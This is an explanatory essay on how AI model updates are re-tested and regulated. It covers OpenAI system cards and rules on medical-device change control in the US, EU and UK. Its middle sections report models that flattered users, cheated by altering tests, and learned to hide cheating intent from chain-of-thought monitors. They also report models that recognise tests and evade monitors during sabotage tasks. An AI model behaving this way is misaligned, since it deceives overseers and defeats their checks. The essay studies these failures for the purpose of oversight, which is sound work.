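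The safety tests for the GPT-4o update focused mainly on users with bad intentions, but flattery harms users who have none. Rerunning a test suite therefore protects only the properties it covers, and only if a failure can block the update.

According to OpenAI, many people had also begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. A test suite that was adequate for the old uses could have become inadequate even if the model had stayed the same.

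After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. The new tests should catch another flattering update, but the company still depends on its testers' impressions and on what it learns after release to find problems that nobody has a test for.

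### What OpenAI now retests

OpenAI has since added some of the missing tests. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the company's published report on GPT-5's safety tests, compared two versions of the model on new tests for emotional reliance and mental health.

By the following year, OpenAI was including such tests in its report on a minor update. Its August card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), covers new versions of two models, Sol and Luna. OpenAI reran tests for harmful content, resistance to manipulation, medical advice and factual errors, among others. It also simulated long conversations with difficult users, because some problems appear only after many exchanges. The table gives the percentage of responses that broke OpenAI's rules in three successive ChatGPT models.

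| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 14.8 | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| Emotional reliance, simulated conversations | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Sexual content | 1.1 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9 | 6.1 | 7.8 |

These rates are much higher than in ordinary use because OpenAI builds the tests around cases its models handle badly and turns off ChatGPT's surrounding filters.

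The increase for self-harm between June and August was statistically significant. OpenAI released the model anyway, because a trial with real users had shown no increase in bad responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It said it would look into why the two results differed.

As in April 2025, the evidence conflicted and the decision followed the user trial. The later trial was better evidence because it measured harmful responses themselves, not just approval. But a trial may include few of the long, difficult conversations that the simulation produces on purpose, so it could miss a problem that affects a small number of vulnerable people.

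The last row shows a different weakness. OpenAI reports no significant difference between the June and August models on sexual content involving minors. Their rates of 6.1 and 7.8 percent are close, but the rate in May was 0.9 percent. Although some of that rise may be chance, comparing every version with a fixed starting point, as Hamm and Zhang do, would have drawn attention to it.

The August card has no section on sycophancy. The tests of emotional reliance cover some of the same behavior, and OpenAI may run other tests that it doesn't publish. Still, an outsider cannot tell from the card whether the sycophancy of April 2025 has come back.

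### Results carried over from an earlier version

OpenAI did not rerun everything for the August update. The card describes three places where it relied on other evidence:

- **A biology test.** OpenAI uses three tests to decide whether a model could help experts create new biological threats, and goes by the majority. Sol scored 5.27 percent on one, against a warning level of 30, and 12.55 percent on another, against a level of 90. The third could no longer change the verdict, so OpenAI skipped it and pointed to the July version's result, which was also below the warning level.
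- **Hacking tests.** OpenAI ran these on nearly finished versions of the models. It says that it added no training meant to improve hacking between those versions and the final ones.
- **Self-improvement tests.** OpenAI skipped these because the new Sol had similar abilities to the July version on several tests of intelligence, and the July version had been below the level of concern.

The first omission is sound, in the sense used for verification tools, because under OpenAI's majority rule, no result on the third test could have changed the decision. The other two omissions rest on a judgement that the versions are alike, which is plausible over a few weeks. But harmless training can weaken a model's refusals, as the fine-tuning experiments showed, so the fact that a developer did not aim to change an ability is only weak evidence that it stayed the same.

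Similarity arguments also become outdated. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first publicly released OpenAI model to reach the company's "High" level for self-improvement. A developer who kept applying the old verdict to each new version would have missed that it was no longer true.

Between 3 September and 17 November 2026, OpenAI published system cards or addenda for at least six releases in the GPT-6 family, about one every two weeks. Some of these updates get a wide range of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an October update, includes tests of whether the models obey restrictions, heed warnings and avoid deceiving users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, adds a test of whether the model leaves a planted temptation alone while working on hard hacking problems.

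Anthropic also publishes system cards for minor versions. Its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. For a release like this, a test of the bare model applies to both products, but the developer has to test each set of safeguards separately.

Retesting does find problems. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), that OpenAI saw its new models had become easier to manipulate into giving harmful help and adjusted what they refuse. Mowshowitz says the adjustment only partly offset this vulnerability.

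Developers also have to decide which old tests to keep. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company reran attacks that had worked in earlier rounds of testing. It also used a fixed set of attacks, taking half the prompts from an attacking program that had played no part in training, to check whether the model had learned to resist attacks it hadn't practised on. The company dropped two older tests because recent models nearly always pass them. Such tests no longer measure progress, but without them a later regression could go unnoticed unless the harder replacements cover the same failures.

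### Updates every two hours

Even two weeks is much longer than the one and a half to two hours that a cycle takes for Cursor Tab, the code-suggestion tool from the first section. OpenAI needed about two days of monitoring to recognise the problem with GPT-4o, and Cursor Tab could go through 24 to 32 cycles in that time.

On that schedule, developers can run automated tests before each release, but they have little time for experts to talk to the model or for a user trial to finish. A fault that takes two days to notice would already have affected the data for dozens of later versions, so going back one version would not remove it. Developers would need to keep older versions and know which ones came before the fault.

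Cursor Tab learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions, a signal similar to ChatGPT's thumbs-up. If a programmer accepts code that looks right but contains a security flaw, the model learns to write more code like it. The stakes are usually lower than with personal advice, and programmers can test the code, a check that does not depend on whether they liked the suggestion.

### When an update spoils the test

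GPT-4o's review had no test for the property that failed. An update can also damage a test that used to work.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it to check whether a model is cheating, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but learned to hide its intent.

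The penalty had made the reasoning less useful as evidence, so Baker and colleagues advise developers not to put strong training pressure on models' reasoning. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have recorded an improvement. To notice the damage, a developer needs a second source of evidence, such as a record of what the model did.

A model can also make a test less informative by recognising it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, the measured rate is 5 percent. If the next version recognises 80 percent of them, the measured rate drops to 2 percent, although its behaviour in real use has not changed.

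Recent cards suggest that this is becoming a practical problem. OpenAI checks GPT-6 Astra's reasoning for "metagaming", which means thinking about how someone will grade or monitor the work as well as about the work itself. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model reliable in other settings. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, but scored about the same on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores may hide a decline, because tests become more misleading as models get better at spotting them.

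Nobody knows how large the effect is. A model may notice that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. The measurement is also incomplete, because OpenAI counts metagaming only when the model writes it down, and Baker and colleagues' experiment shows that training can change what a model writes without a matching change in what it does.

Watching models in real use avoids part of this problem, because the tasks are real rather than simulated. OpenAI now runs an automated monitor whenever outside users have GPT-6 Astra use tools. But OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks when testers told it to. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this kind of monitoring. A monitor that worked on one version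 may therefore miss the same behaviour in the next, so developers have to retest the monitor as well as the model with every update.

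## Medical software approved together with its future changes

OpenAI chooses which tests to rerun when it updates a chatbot, but makers of medical software in the United States normally have to submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its first application to sell the device, describing future changes and the tests they must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without applying again.

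### What the US statute allows

Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices* covers two routes to market. High-risk devices need approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Most medium-risk devices need clearance, which the manufacturer can get by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate. On either route, the manufacturer does not have to apply again for a change that is "consistent with" its authorised plan.

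The U.S. Code requires a cleared device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, and to remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The first requirement stops a manufacturer from getting a weak product onto the market by promising to improve it later. The FDA can also require a plan to include updated labels, notices if the device fails to work, and performance checks, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises US law.

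Under the U.S. Code, a competitor's predicate for comparison must be the version that the FDA originally authorised, not one changed under a plan. Without this rule, a second device could match a changed version of the first, a third could match a changed version of the second, and small losses could add up from product to product.

### The three parts of a plan

The current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It also covers a third route to market, called De Novo, for new kinds of device that have no predicate. The December 2024 version of the same guidance divides a plan into three parts:

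1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

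The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

The FDA first proposed such plans in a 2019 discussion paper. One example in the paper is software for intensive care that analyses a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the software on new data so that it raises fewer false alarms but detects at least as many real emergencies. The description of modifications states this goal, and the protocol sets out which data the manufacturer will use and how it will measure false alarms and missed emergencies.

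If a retrained version fails its test, the FDA expects the manufacturer to record the failure and not release that change. The version already in use stays in place, as it does when the insulin controller's algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

A plan can include updates that the software makes automatically and updates that differ between hospitals or patients, so in principle it could cover a device that learns continuously. For the insulin controller, the description could list the permitted ranges of CR and CF, and the protocol could specify the statistical test. For a neural network, the description could instead give a certified range of weights. In 2019, however, the FDA noted that the AI software it had authorised typically had "locked" algorithms, which do not change with use. A plan for such software authorises a series of frozen versions, each tested before release.

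### What needs a new submission

In the intensive-care example, the manufacturer also finds during retraining that the software can now predict instability 15 minutes before it begins. The FDA's paper treats this as outside the plan, so the manufacturer has to apply again before it can offer the new function. Clinicians would respond differently to a prediction than to an alarm about current instability, and a wrong prediction could lead them to treat a patient who was never going to become unstable. The tests in the original plan did not measure that risk.

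In another of the paper's examples, doctors use software to analyse photographs of skin lesions. The manufacturer can extend it to other cameras if the plan describes the cameras and the tests. Giving the software directly to patients requires a new submission, because patients may take poor photographs or wrongly decide that they do not need a doctor.

A listed change can also fall outside a plan if the manufacturer makes it in a way the plan doesn't allow, for example by replacing the agreed test with an easier one. The manufacturer then has to follow the FDA's ordinary rules for changed devices, which require a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Rewriting the plan generally requires a new submission too. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the guidance includes a flowchart to help manufacturers decide whether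 they need a new submission.

### A plan for heart ultrasound software

The FDA was authorising such plans before the 2022 law. In February 2020, it authorised one along with Caption Guidance, software that tells a user how to move an ultrasound probe to get clear images of the heart. In one study for the application, eight nurses who were not ultrasound experts used the software to scan 240 patients, and five cardiologists judged the quality of the images.

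The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol for future changes. The manufacturer must say how much the device's technical specifications or medical uses could change before the changes might significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. It must also specify in advance the measurements, analysis and acceptance criteria for testing any change within the protocol. This prevents the manufacturer from training a new version first and then choosing a test that the new version happens to pass.

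The rule does not require a proof that the software will give good instructions for every patient. Such a proof would need an exact definition of a good instruction and a model of every heart, probe and user, so tests on images and patients are more practical.

### How much a passed test shows

Suppose a plan for the intensive-care software requires each new version to detect at least 90 percent of emergencies. A retrained version detects 186 out of 200 in a test, or 93 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the lower limit on its true detection rate is about 89 percent, so the test does not show that the version meets the requirement. If the version had detected 930 out of 1,000, the same measured rate, the lower limit would be about 91.5 percent, which is enough. The protocol therefore needs to specify whether the 90 percent requirement applies to the measured rate or to its lower limit.

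An average can also hide a failure in one group of patients. If the 14 missed emergencies all came from a group of 20 children, the software would have detected every emergency in the other 180 patients but only 6 of the 20 in the children. The FDA's guidance says a device must stay safe and effective across all the populations it is intended for, so a good protocol sets a separate requirement for each important group and collects enough cases to test it.

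Small losses that each test permits can also add up over repeated updates. Hamm and Zhang prevent this by comparing every version with the starting one. The statute's rule on predicates does not help because it applies to comparisons made in new applications, so the manufacturer's own protocol has to require comparison with the starting version or set a fixed minimum.

Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied this problem in 2021 by simulating automatic approval policies for medical software. They called the gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where each new drug in a series can be slightly worse than the last. Bio-creep occurred regularly under simple policies that did not control the overall rate of bad approvals. Policies that controlled that rate limited the decline and still approved most of the useful changes. These results assume that the patients and the source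 of the data stay the same, which a hospital cannot guarantee.

A plan is most useful when the manufacturer can predict the changes, such as adding a new scanner or retraining on more patients. It is less useful when the software's surroundings change unexpectedly. For example, if a hospital starts treating patients earlier, the intensive-care software could miss more emergencies even though its code and weights are the same. A test that runs only before updates would not detect this problem, because no planned update has occurred.

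### Predetermined changes in EU law

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. A high-risk AI system must go through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before a company can sell it and again after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

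Systems that keep learning have an exception. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. The provider must also explain in that documentation how the system will continue to comply.

The exception covers changes in performance as well as changes in the system, so declaring only that a model will learn from new data is not enough. Suppose a provider documents that its diagnostic system will keep a detection rate between 92 and 97 percent as it learns. If the rate falls to 88 percent, the exception does not cover the change, even if the provider used the training method it described. Whether the provider then needs a new assessment depends on whether the fall affects compliance.

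The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it learns from. For example, software might give patients from one group low priority, so they receive fewer tests. Their illnesses would appear less often in later records, and training on those records could lower their priority further. A list of permitted changes would not reveal this, so the provider has to design the learning process to prevent it.

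These duties do not apply yet. After an amendment to the Act in July 2026, they begin on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Manufacturers of medical devices must also follow the EU's medical device rules, which have their own requirements for changes.

### The UK's recommendations

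The United Kingdom also intends to adopt change control plans. Guidance from the NHS, the country's public health service, says that new rules from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) are due to introduce them. The guidance also raises the question of how regulators can allow meaningful changes without compromising safety.

An independent commission set up by the MHRA discussed the plans in March 2026. According to the MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2026), its members asked how much performance data regulators would see, and whether one plan could cover a whole category of technology. They agreed on the need to consider how to combine the plans with monitoring after release. They also asked how to monitor AI systems that can produce other AI systems, a kind of change that would be particularly hard to list in advance.

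The commission published its 44 recommendations in September in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission expects that as AI devices become more adaptive, manufacturers and regulators will find it harder and less practical to foresee and check changes before sale. It therefore wants the MHRA to provide clear ways to manage and authorise changes in advance, together with better evidence from devices in use.

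One proposal is staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars in Britain. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation once the model had performed well. This could reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for, while limiting the number of patients affected. It would work best for problems that appear early, because a device can still deteriorate after full authorisation.

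For that reason, the commission also recommends monitoring devices for as long as they are in use. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in NHS hospitals, says in the same announcement that performance can change once a system is in routine use. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation and sat on the commission, says the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to do this monitoring.

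Another recommendation reported in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) is to track which version of a device is in use. Suppose a hospital notices that its software has missed several strokes. If the records show that all the errors came from version 6, the manufacturer can investigate that update and restore version 5. Without version records, investigators might combine results from several versions and find that the average looks normal.

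Some devices can also exceed their approved purpose without an update. The MHRA's AI Airlock, the regulator's supervised testing programme for medical AI, found that devices based on generative AI can do things they were not designed for if they have no guardrails. For example, a summarising tool might start to suggest diagnoses when a doctor phrases a request differently. A change control plan would not catch this, because the manufacturer has changed nothing.

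The UK government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The same day, the MHRA opened applications for the next phase of the AI Airlock, which will focus on monitoring after release, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The response sets out first steps for each recommendation but does not itself change the rules that manufacturers must follow.

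### When a general-purpose model changes

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have too many uses for a developer to list every permitted change and test. The laws that cover them mostly require developers to assess and report significant updates themselves. Developers do not have to get a regulator's approval first.

In the EU, developers of the most advanced models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, they must write a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been "materially undermined". Further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use can all undermine it. If developers make such a change deliberately, they must finish the new report before releasing the change. They must also update the reports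 for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

This trigger depends on the original safety argument, so even a small change can count if it removes something the argument relied on. Suppose a developer argues that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks because it cannot run code. Giving the model a tool for running code would undermine the argument without changing any weights. The trigger has a weakness, because the duty applies only after the developer notices the problem.

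A different test applies when another company modifies the model. The European Commission's guidelines treat that company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Computing power is easy to measure but is a weak indicator of safety. In fine-tuning experiments by Cao and colleagues, training on only 1,600 harmless examples, which takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power, was often enough to weaken a model's refusals.

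California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Frontier models are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

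California's law leaves the largest developers to explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. It would not have required OpenAI to test its April 2025 update for flattery, because the risk assessment it requires covers only catastrophic harm. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law and also requires reports on substantially modified models.

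A model that changes every two hours is hard to fit into these rules. Each update might be too small to count as substantial, but a hundred of them could produce a very different model. A developer could instead compare each new version with the last one it reported on, and publish a new report once the total difference became substantial.
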